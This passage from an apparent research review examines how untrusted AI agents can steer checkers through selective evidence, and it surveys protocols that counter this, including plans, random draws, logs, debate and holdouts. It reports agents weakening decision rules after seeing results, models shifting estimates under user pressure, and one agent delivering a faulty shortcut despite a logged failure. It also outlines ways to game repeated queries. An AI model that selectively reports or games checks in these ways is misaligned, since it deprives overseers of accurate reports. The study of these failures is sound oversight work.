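| "Support" verdicts, instruction to seek support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Significant negative estimates, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Significant negative estimates, instruction to seek support | 26.0% | 24.7% |

The stated belief had no visible effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a tiny change in the direction opposite to the belief. The small changes in the verdicts could easily be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the belief changed the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and years. But with 20 runs, none of the individual changes was large enough to rule out chance, so the claim about methods is tentative.

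When instructed to seek supportive results, Claude Code gave a "support" verdict in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates changed no more than chance could explain. The same instruction barely affected Codex. The finding therefore comes from one agent and one question, and it is not evidence of deception, because Claude Code had been told to seek such results.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, for instance that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Under the instruction to seek support, it did so in only eight plans, and the number of conclusions in which it quoted such a rule fell from ten to two.

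Their counts show that this cannot be the whole explanation. Under that instruction, 12 plans had no rule, so at least six of the 18 "support" verdicts must have come from the eight runs with a rule. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reached that verdict. A rule in the plan did little to prevent a "support" verdict once the agent had a reason to get around it. In one run, Claude Code decided after the analysis that it was enough for 16 of 18 estimates to point in the right direction.

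This is strong evidence that the analyst shouldn't decide the verdict. A separate checker applying the four-of-six rule to the estimates would have had little reason to change its verdicts, because the estimates had hardly changed. It would also have ignored the agent's explanation of why a weaker standard was appropriate. Human analysts have the same weakness to some degree. In the original immigration study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

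But the benefit depends on what the checker receives. In this experiment, the checker could have received every estimate. If the agent had handed over only its preferred estimate, as Miao and colleagues' agents did, the result would have reflected the agent's selection even if the checker had applied the rule perfectly.

### Pressure when the true answer is known

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare, so neither experiment can show which estimates were closer to it. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, used simulated data instead. Their dataset contained five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. By the end of the period, prices had risen by 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, an average rise of 4.17%.

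The increases came gradually. A competent analysis that averages over all departments and the whole period after the merger therefore shows an increase of only about 2%. An analyst has to notice both the delay and the differences between departments to recover the full effect.

Allen and Peterson gave this task to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A neutral prompt asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In a second prompt, the user wanted to show that they do, and in a third, that they do not. Including repeated runs and a second version of the data with the hospitals relabelled as shops, the experiment produced 2,160 responses.

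The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often changed their answers most under pressure. When the user wanted no effect, the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. When the user wanted an increase, the better models generally reported larger increases. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several reasonable analyses and infer which result the user hopes for has more ways to produce that result.

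The stability measure may exaggerate this trade-off. It divides the fall in a model's estimate by the model's estimate under the neutral prompt. If an accurate model goes from 2% to 1% and a poor one goes from 10% to 9%, both fall by one point, but the measure records a 50% fall for the accurate model and a 10% fall for the poor one. Poor models that overestimate the effect therefore look more stable than they are.

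Allen and Peterson also recorded every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model might calculate a rise of 1.8%, decide under pressure that it was not convincing, and report no effect. Allen and Peterson would then record a change in the estimate, even though only the verdict had changed. Their result therefore does not clearly contradict Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that verdicts can change while estimates stay the same. But the analysis also appears to have changed. The models generally used fixed effects most often under the neutral prompt. Fixed effects are the standard way to remove permanent differences between hospitals.

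Pressure did not always make the method worse. Very few responses accounted for the gradual rise, and those that did came mostly from leading models that were trying to show an increase. Because there really was an increase, a biased search sometimes led to a better method than a neutral one. If few agents account for the gradual rise, an analysis that does so and gets close to 4.17% could have a low m-value and look suspicious even if it is correct, because a low m-value shows only that a result is unusual among the analyses tried.

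Another study found that mild pressure has less effect. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues observed the two coding agents in 640 sessions. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates this way, but ordinary requests and those that merely hinted at a preferred direction caused only modest shifts.

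### Why the experiments disagree

The sharpest conflict is between the two experiments on immigration, which used similar beliefs, overlapping data and agents from the same two companies. The main differences in design are these:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications per run | 100 | About 53 (Claude Code) or 18 (Codex) |
| Plan before any results | No | Yes |
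| Reminders of the belief | In every round | None after the opening |
| Estimates compared | One chosen by each agent | All that each agent reported |
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration and neutral |

The number of specifications cannot explain much by itself, although an agent with more results has more extreme ones to choose from. If the results were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would lie on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with 100 results, 2.3 with 53, and 1.8 with 18. Claude Code in the second experiment thus had nearly as much room for selection as the agents in the first. The important difference is that its estimates entered the comparison regardless of their values.

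That explains the final selection but not the gap that had already opened during exploration. In the first of the ten rounds, Miao and colleagues' agents had been told their beliefs but had not yet seen results from an earlier round, so they were in much the same position as agents writing a plan. Their results were almost identical across personas. The two experiments therefore agree where their conditions are most alike, which suggests that a stated belief has most of its effect when an agent can react to results.

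Repeated reminders could also have contributed. Miao and colleagues told their agents at the start of every round to recall their perspective, so the agents had received ten reminders by the time the gap was largest. One reminder did not produce a gap in the first round, but the agents also saw more results in later rounds, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Repeating the ten rounds with a single reminder would help to separate them.

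Alizadeh and colleagues also discouraged bias more actively, telling the agents not to tune their results and mentioning that an earlier study had found no general effect. Their comparison was less sensitive too. If opposed beliefs push estimates equally far in opposite directions, the gap between neutral and one side is only half the gap between the two sides, and 20 runs may be too few to detect it. The model versions also differed, although Allen and Peterson's results give no reason to assume that newer models resist pressure better.

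The explanation that fits best is that agents drift when they can see results, revise their methods and report only the estimate they prefer. Allen and Peterson's models had that freedom, since they wrote no plan and could report a single headline figure. If this is right, planning the analysis before the data are available and reporting all the estimates should remove much of the bias in the analysis, while a separate checker deals with bias in the verdict.

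A plan gives less protection against an agent that can predict what result each method will produce. Miao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a specification's estimate would be positive, using a description of its methods, the sample size and the number of countries. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it identified which was positive 92% of the time. The classifier had been trained on thousands of results from the same data. An agent that had analysed similar data before might know enough to write a biased plan without seeing any new results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which researchers adjust a language model's prompts until its output suits them. It proposes preregistering the analysis for a model that the researchers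 cannot yet have tried.

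## How judges handle one-sided evidence and whether an opponent helps

A checker that sees only what a gatherer chose to show can still reach a sound verdict if it accounts for how the evidence was selected. Experiments suggest that people correct for this selection, but not enough. An owner who doubts that the checker can correct for it may add a second gatherer with the opposite goal, which will look for evidence the first one left out.

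### People shown chosen evidence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple laboratory game to test the unravelling argument, which holds that a gatherer's silence reveals that its evidence is unfavourable. A sender had information and could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

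Feedback helps a receiver learn how to interpret silence. Suppose a program's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a receiver who hears nothing guesses 3. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, so the average quality of their programs is 1.5. A receiver who learns this will guess 1.5 next time. Only senders with a 1 then gain from silence, so the guess soon falls to 1. A payroll checker seldom gets this feedback, because faults in a released program can take months to appear and nobody may ever find out whether the programs it held back were sound.

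In the 2026 version of their experiment, Farina and colleagues gave the sender more evidence to choose from. The sender knew the truth and had up to 50 pieces of noisy evidence about it, but could show the receiver at most one in some treatments and at most three in others. The sender could not forge evidence, and the receiver knew how many pieces the sender had.

Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more evidence to choose from, so they understood that they were seeing a selection. But their guesses were still too high in every treatment. Their mistakes were about as large when the sender had selected evidence as when the sender had concealed some, and selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. A checker under hidden testing has a harder task than these receivers because it usually doesn't know how many results the gatherer had.

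Farina and colleagues point out that forcing the sender to fill its quota would achieve little when there is plenty of evidence, because the sender can fill it with good results. They also found that a minority of senders held back misleadingly good evidence when the truth was bad. This made the evidence more informative than the theory predicts, but a company has no reason to count on an untrusted AI to do the same.

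People can also overlook a missing topic. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders who could disclose two attributes expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but the receivers did not become more suspicious. A payroll agent that reports the program's speed and leaves out its accuracy could benefit from the same lack of suspicion.

### AI judges with both sides in front of them

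Related recent experiments test how AI judges respond to mixed or visibly flawed evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models factual claims with evidence that human annotators had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

The dataset's own label for 150 of the claims was "conflicting". One was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

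Xu then tested four newer models individually. Detailed instructions told them not to reduce a mixed case to one side, and gave three worked examples. A neutral version only named the four answers and explained each briefly. The models picked a side on these shares of the conflicting claims:

| Model | Detailed instructions | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
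| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |

The models could often detect the conflict. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted evidence for each side in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models' answers to this question were too unreliable to interpret. In another trial, each model listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving its verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side in 27 cases where the evidence conflicted, and its own list contained opposing evidence in 18 of them.

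After making the list, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it also called the evidence conflicting on 11 more claims where it was labeled one-sided in the dataset. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from a general shift toward answering "conflicting".

The dataset's labels are uncertain too. When two reviewers independently checked 20 of the claims, one judged three to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, with no claim picked by both. The percentages therefore measure disagreement with the dataset rather than proven error. Even so, a change of wording moved the percentages for three of the four models by more than 30 points, a large shift for a judge that is supposed to be the fixed part of the system.

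In Xu's experiment, the evidence was complete and no gatherer had selected it. The experiment is still relevant because an opponent's job is to turn one-sided evidence into mixed evidence, and much of that work is wasted if the judge picks a side even when the evidence is mixed.

### Twenty-four defective dossiers

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies AI agents that reconfigure computer networks. After a change, trusted software collects observations from the routers (the devices that direct traffic) into a dossier, and a verifier decides whether the dossier shows that the change worked.

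The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four defective copies of each, with one visible defect per copy. Two AI verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every dossier three times. Both accepted all six sound dossiers and all 24 defective ones every time. A small rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected the 24 defective ones.

Only some of the defects resemble steering by selection:

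| Defect | Resemblance to selection |
|---|---|
| An outdated snapshot | Close. The observation may have been accurate when someone made it, and a gatherer can choose when to look. |
| An observation that a later one contradicts | Close. A gatherer can rely on the favourable result and pass over the other. |
| Output attributed to a command that the rules did not call for | Partial. A gatherer could run an easier test than the agreed one, but a false attribution would be forgery. |
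| A monitoring summary presented as raw router output | Little. Choosing a summary is selection, but calling it raw output is a false statement. |

Another of their experiments tests only the effect of choosing when to observe. They took nine dossiers of satisfactory observations, then introduced a fault into the network. A method that judged only the content of the observations accepted all nine, although the network no longer worked. When it received new observations made after the fault, it rejected all nine. Simple code checked whether anything had changed since each observation, and it rejected the outdated dossiers every time.

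The rule-based checker had an advantage because the researchers wrote it for these four defects, and it would miss a fifth kind. The AI verifiers were also small models, and the 24 defective dossiers came from only six originals. But the result suggests that an owner who knows of a defect should write a rule against it rather than rely on a model to detect it. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from the AI verifier in any of their experiments.

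### What an opponent can add in theory

Suppose the payroll company employs two agents, one that wants the program released and one that wants it held. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the simplest argument for employing both, which comes from a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. If the agents can prove what they know, and at least one of them wants the truth known whatever it is, the checker will learn it. The agent that wants the program held will show the fault if there is one, and the other will show proof that the program is sound if there isn't. The checker doesn't need to interpret anyone's silence, so even a naive checker gets the right answer.

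This argument assumes that the agents already have conclusive evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica study gatherers who initially know no more than the checker and choose which public tests to run. In their earlier example, a prosecutor stopped once the judge's belief in guilt reached her threshold of 0.5, and she was right in only 70% of cases, so an opponent could improve her accuracy considerably.

If a defence lawyer can also order any test she likes, and tests are free and unlimited, the judge learns the truth every time. When the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 but below 1, the judge would convict, so the defence has nothing to lose from another test and might win an acquittal. When it is above 0 but below 0.5, the judge would acquit, so the prosecutor has nothing to lose. Both sides want to stop only when the probability reaches 0 or 1.

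The result depends on what each side is able to test. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition destroys information. Two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half of all patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy the better one only if it is more than 50% likely to work for them. Each company can either reveal for which patients its own drug works, or reveal nothing. The companies' shares of all patients are:

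| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies had colluded, both would have revealed everything, and each would have sold to 34% of patients. The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would then willingly reveal the failures of its rival's drug.

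In general, they prove that competition is guaranteed not to yield less information than collusion, whatever the gatherers want, if and only if each gatherer could produce alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. Two agents don't meet this condition if each tests only a program it wrote. They might meet it if both have full access to the same program and the necessary skill and budget.

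The proof also assumes that tests take no time or resources, that the gatherers move at the same time and have no private knowledge, and that nobody can drown out a rival's evidence with useless material. If the gatherers take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of what the other would reveal in reply. The last assumption fails when a checker reads only part of a long record, since an agent can bury one failure under 10,000 trivial passes.

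People behave roughly as the theory suggests. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared one sender with two opposed senders who acted in turn and in public. The two senders together revealed more than the single sender, but not everything.

### An opponent before a naive checker

When two opponents each show only part of the evidence, their selections do not automatically cancel out. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study a checker that simply averages the results it sees. One advocate wants a high average and the other wants a low one, and each chooses which results to show from its own pool of genuine results.

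In their example, a fifth of the results are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. Suppose each advocate has 100 results, of which 20 are nines and 80 are fours. One advocate shows its 20 nines and the other shows its 80 fours. If every result carries the same weight, the checker sees 100 results that average

(20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5,

which is correct. Both sides selected as hard as they could, and the checker made no allowance for it. The two selections cancel because nines are rare, so the advocate who wants a high average has few to show.

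If the rules instead give the two advocates equal time, the 20 nines count for as much as the 80 fours, and the checker arrives at 6.5. It would also arrive at 6.5 if only one result in 100 were a nine, although the true average would then be 4.05. Cao and Sun find that in large pools, when advocates can move all their weight onto their best results, the truth no longer affects the verdict, which depends only on the most extreme possible results and on how the rules divide the time.

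The difference is what happens to the weight of a withheld result. In the version that works, each result has its own slot, and withholding a result leaves its slot empty. A payroll company could imitate this by registering every test before anyone runs it. The cancellation is exact only for large pools, and giving both sides equal weight is sure to work only if their pools come from the same population. Even then, the checker's estimate is less precise than with full disclosure. Cao and Sun cite a 1996 model by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi with a similar result, in which a jury that naively treats the evidence as random still decides correctly when both litigants produce evidence.

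### Debate and the single adviser

The best-known way to use an opponent in AI research is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two copies of a powerful, untrusted model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a trusted model, decides between them. The method works only if the judge tends to find true arguments more persuasive than false ones. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

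How debate compares with consultancy depends on which answer the consultant defends. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate beat consultancy in studies by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024). The consultants in those studies argued for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always deferred to them would have been right half the time.

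Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried open consultancy, in which the model chooses the answer it defends. When the model is usually right, open consultancy is much harder to beat than consultancy with a randomly assigned answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge is right 80% of the time after a debate. Debate then easily beats deferring to a consultant with a randomly assigned side, but it does worse than open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which any such method had beaten open consultancy.

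A gatherer with its own aim fits neither comparison. An agent that wants every program released will argue that every program is sound. If only 30% of programs are sound, a judge who defers to it is right 30% of the time, so an opponent could improve the judge's accuracy far more than it could against a mostly honest adviser.

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on open consultancy with human judges. In the preliminary one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after talking to GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time by itself. People who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers, a one-round debate, were right 73% of the time, about as often as if they had simply accepted the model's answers.

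In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research guidance that GPT-4 had written to help check that answer. The group with guidance was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance.

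The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less then. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. GPT-4's suggestions for what to research may have encouraged this mistake. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions would probably have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

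In effect, GPT-4 helped decide where its own judges looked. Most of its suggestions were unhelpful, even though it was not known to be trying to mislead them. A separate opponent with a reason to find mistakes might have written better suggestions, but the experiment did not include such an opponent. The models are also old, and Recchia and colleagues stress that they did not test multi-round debates.

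#### Genuine quotations, free selection

A debate can require each side to support its argument with quotations that a program checks against the source. This ensures that the quotations are genuine, so the debaters can only choose which ones to use. The payroll agent is limited to selection in the same way under hidden testing.

Suppose the source is a log of 1,000 payroll tests, with 990 passes and ten failures. A single adviser arguing for release can quote 20 passes, and the quotation checker will confirm them all. If the dispute is whether the program ever makes a mistake, an opponent can win by quoting one failure. But if the dispute is whether more than 5% of the tests failed, and each side quotes ten results, the judge sees ten passes and ten failures. This is the equal-time problem from Cao and Sun's example. Checking the quotations does not solve it, because the judge needs a count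 of the whole log.

### When an opponent fails

An opponent helps only if its goal is to get the opposite verdict. Telling an AI agent to argue for holding the program back does not guarantee that it will try. If both agents aim to get the program released, perhaps because they are copies of one model with the same unintended goal, neither aims to reveal a fault, and Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails. The second agent can search where it expects to find no faults and report that it found none.

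Two models may also fail in the same way without sharing an aim. Zhang and colleagues' verifiers ran on different models but accepted the same 24 defective dossiers. In Xu's panel of three, the majority wrongly picked a side in 27 cases with complete votes. All three models picked that side in 14 cases, and two outvoted a dissenter in the other 13. These models judged evidence rather than gathering it, but an opponent that shares the first agent's blind spots will miss the same evidence.

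An opponent may also find it easier to attack the other side than to look for evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi) models a court in which each party can question the other to suggest that it withheld something relevant. Without safeguards, this questioning makes the court's decisions worse.

Even a sincere opponent will give up if the missing evidence costs too much to find. Suppose a faulty program gets one payslip in 10,000 wrong, each random test costs five cents, and the opponent earns $2,000 for finding an error. If it thinks there is a probability f that the program is faulty, the next test is worth

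f × 1/10,000 × $2,000 = f × 20 cents

to it, so it continues only while f is above 25%. Starting from a 70% chance of a fault, it gives up after about 19,500 correct payslips. By then it has missed one faulty program in seven. If the reward were $500, each test would be worth at most five cents even if a fault were certain, and the opponent would not start.

The agent that wrote the program may know where the fault is and can avoid it with no extra work, while its opponent has to search for it. If the opponent reports no fault, that is therefore weak evidence unless the checker knows how thoroughly the opponent searched. The chance of a fault is 25% if the opponent has reported nothing after 19,500 recorded tests, but still 70% if it never started searching.

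## Search rules set by the checker

A checker that doesn't trust the gatherer's choices can make some of them itself. Before anyone sees results, it fixes a search protocol that sets which tests to run, how many to run, and what to report. The possible rules differ in their drawbacks and in which of the gatherer's four choices (tests, form, stopping and disclosure) they remove.

### Random draws

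Suppose the payroll program has 100 areas, such as overtime and pension contributions, and ten of them contain a fault that any test of the area would reveal. The agent knows which ten, tests 20 of the others and finds nothing wrong. A checker that assumes the agent picked those 20 at random works out the chance that all ten faulty areas escaped testing:

80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91 = 9.5%.

The verifier therefore counts the clean result as favoring a sound program by more than ten to one. If it began 50% confident that the program was sound, it ends 91% confident. But the clean result was certain whether or not the program was sound, so it isn't evidence either way.

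If the checker draws the 20 areas itself at random, 9.5% is the correct figure, and drawing 25 areas gives a 95% chance of finding a fault. Random draws prevent the AI from steering the checker by choosing which tests to run. If the checker also sets the number of draws and reads the results directly, the AI can't steer it by choosing when to stop or which results to disclose.

The drawback of random testing is that rare faults take many tests to find. If a fault affects a share s of cases, n random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Finding it with 95% probability takes 59 tests if it affects 5% of cases, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%.

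The checker can find errors with fewer draws by sampling separately from groups where errors are likely. Suppose half a percent of payslips belong to employees who change tax code in mid-month, and the program gets one in 20 of those wrong. Finding such an error takes about 12,000 draws from the whole payroll but only 59 from within the group.

The agent must not write the list of areas. If it merged the ten faulty areas into one called "miscellaneous", 20 random draws from the resulting 91 areas would include the faulty one only 22% of the time. The checker should also draw the cases after the agent has handed over the program, or the agent could make sure those cases work.

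When checks are limited, choosing them at random is not always best. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check only one of two aspects of a request, while the speaker knows both. They look for the rule that minimizes the listener's mistakes when the speaker will say whatever wins acceptance.

Whether an untrusted AI can steer the checker depends on what makes a request for evidence acceptable. Suppose a program must be both accurate and secure, and has an independent 50% chance of being each. If the agent chooses which quality to have checked, every program with at least one of them passes, including the 50% of all programs that have only one and should be rejected. If a coin flip decides, the checker wrongly accepts 25% of all programs.

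Now suppose each quality has a score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the program is acceptable if the two scores add up to at least 1. If a coin flip decides which score the checker sees, and the checker accepts scores of at least 0.5, the checker misjudges 25% of programs. If the agent decides, and the checker accepts only scores of at least 2/3, the checker misjudges about 17%. The agent's choice helps here because the checker sees the higher score and has raised its threshold to allow for the selection.

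### Verifying a learned rule with few samples

An untrusted party can also do the most demanding part of a search and let the checker confirm the result with a few random samples of its own. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) study a client who buys a prediction rule from a company. The company can use cryptography to prove that it ran the training it promised, but not that the training data were representative.

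The client can estimate the rule's error rate from a small sample. It is harder to tell whether the rule is nearly the best of its kind, because an error rate of 15% may be excellent for one problem and poor for another.

For some kinds of rule, the company can prove that no rule of that kind does much better. Suppose the client wants a rule that flags payslips above some amount as likely errors. The company points out that 10% of all payslips are errors below $2,000 and another 10% are correct payslips above $3,000. A cut-off low enough to catch any of those errors also flags all of those correct payslips, and a higher cut-off misses all of those errors, so any cut-off gets at least 10% of payslips wrong. To verify this, the client only has to check the two shares on a random sample.

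Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of d separate cut-offs. Learning such a rule takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while verifying that its error rate is at most about twice the best possible takes roughly √d. If d is 10,000, learning takes about 10,000 samples and verifying takes about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee holds against a company with unlimited computing power.

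In another of their protocols, the verifier needs answers to questions it chooses, but on its own it can get only random examples. It sends its questions to the untrusted party, mixed with some whose answers it already knows. If one question in ten has a known answer and the untrusted party can't tell which, the chance that 30 lies all go undetected is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of rules for which the verifier needs about as many samples as it would to learn the rule without help. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) adds protocols for more classes, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that this verification problem is closely related to testing whether samples come from a distribution that someone has described. All these protocols rely on the mathematical structure of a particular class, and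 an ordinary payroll program lacks such structure.

### Plans submitted before the results

Choosing evidence at random still leaves freedom in how to analyse it. Among human researchers, detailed plans seem to limit that freedom better than registration alone, and Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, explain in theory why plans help. In their model, an analyst who wants a drug approved can hide results but not falsify them, and the regulator doesn't know which results the analyst has. The plan is needed because the two want different things. A researcher working alone would need no plan, since they would have no reason to cheat themselves.

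The best arrangement they find has two steps. Before seeing any data, the analyst names a test that would have the right error rate if every result came in. The regulator then applies that test and assumes the worst about any missing result.

Their example is a trial at two sites. Site 1 delivers a result 90% of the time and site 2 does so 50% of the time, and the regulator wants at most 5% false positives. The figures below follow from that set-up, for a drug with no effect and for one whose effect is twice the standard error at a single site.

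| Regulator's rule | False positives | Real effects detected |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the reported sites as all the data | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Use site 1 only | 4.5% | 57% |
| Use the test that the analyst named in advance | 4.8% | 72% |

Under the naive rule, the analyst reports site 1, site 2 or both, whichever passes. The plan detects almost as many real effects without the extra false positives, because the analyst uses what it knows before it can see which way the results point. The last row assumes the analyst knows in advance which sites will deliver. A payroll agent that knows the pension tests cannot run this week should say so in its plan, because the checker will count them as failures if the agent says so only afterwards.

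If the checker sets a complete plan, the AI can't choose the tests, their form or when to stop. If the checker also assumes the worst about missing results, the AI can't gain by withholding them. As an example of the detail a complete plan needs, Kahan and colleagues ask trial investigators to name a single primary analysis and to specify at least whom it covers, the statistical model, the control variables and how missing data will be treated.

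The worst-case rule makes the checker hold back sound programs when test results are missing for innocent reasons. In Dye's example, half of all tests crash, so the checker would hold back half of the sound programs.

A plan also protects the checker only if the agent submits it before it could have seen the results. When a language model produces the results, the agent can see them in advance by trying prompts. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers register their prompts, settings and a list of eligible future models, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

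Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when presumably it had written none. In the other, they judged from food diaries which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The later day should have fewer half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

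The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases with the reviews and 32 of 44 with the diaries. In the study's own registered experiment, six of seven hacks failed on the first eligible model released after registration. A researcher starting on a random day would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model.

Chance could explain much of the diary result. A coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in 31% of trials, so if the scores were pure noise, 69% of hacks would still vanish on the next model. A fresh draw is supposed to undo selection from noise, so this doesn't count against the protocol. But it makes the experiment weaker evidence about prompts that push most models in the same direction, which are the prompts a capable agent would look for. When an agent presents evidence to an AI checker, this rule stops the agent from choosing the form of that evidence, but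 it adds a delay.

### Logs, budgets and repeated queries

A complete log prevents the AI from choosing which results to disclose. In Sun and colleagues' eigenvector example, the agent found no failures on 500 random matrices per size, then ran a harder test on matrices whose entries differed greatly in scale. The log recorded a failure on a two-by-two matrix in that test, but the agent delivered the faulty shortcut anyway.

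A declared budget limits the agent's choice of when to stop, and it lets the checker know how many attempts to allow for when combining e-processes. To remove the agent's choice completely, the checker must also require it to use the whole budget.

But a log covers only the tests run through the logging system. An agent with its own copy of the payroll program can run 10,000 tests in private and submit the 100 it knows will pass. The owner can prevent this by making the logging system the only way to run the program, but this slows ordinary development. Otherwise the checker has to choose the tests itself.

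Repeated queries are a problem even when the log is complete. Suppose the checker hides the correct yes-or-no answers to 1,000 cases but tells the agent its score after each attempt. The agent submits 100 lists of coin tosses, reverses every list that scores below half, and then answers each case by majority vote among the lists. Each adjusted list is right about 51.3% of the time, and the vote is right about 60% of the time. With 1,000 lists, the vote reaches 79%, but the agent would still do no better than chance on new cases.

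Cynthia Dwork and colleagues designed the "reusable holdout" in 2015 to limit this leak. An analyst with its own dataset asks questions about a hidden one. If the two datasets give similar answers, the system returns the answer from the analyst's data, which reveals very little about the hidden set. If they differ, the system returns the hidden set's answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the hidden set can no longer be used safely. This method makes the answers less precise and requires a larger hidden dataset.

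For a release decision, the checker can use a simpler limit, returning only "pass" or "fail" and stopping at the first pass. Every answer before then is "fail", so the agent gets no scores it could use to improve its next attempt. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts is at most 1%.

### Charges for each attempt

The checker can leave the number of attempts unlimited but make them unprofitable for anyone who expects to fail. Aleksey Tetenov showed in 2016 how to do this by tying a test's threshold to the cost of the experiment and the benefit of approval, according to Ramdas's summary in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026).

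*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and all of them go to trial, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective.

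They also estimate what a company would gain on average by testing a known placebo under three simplified versions of US drug rules, assuming a trial costs $50 million.

| Rule | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter threshold | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

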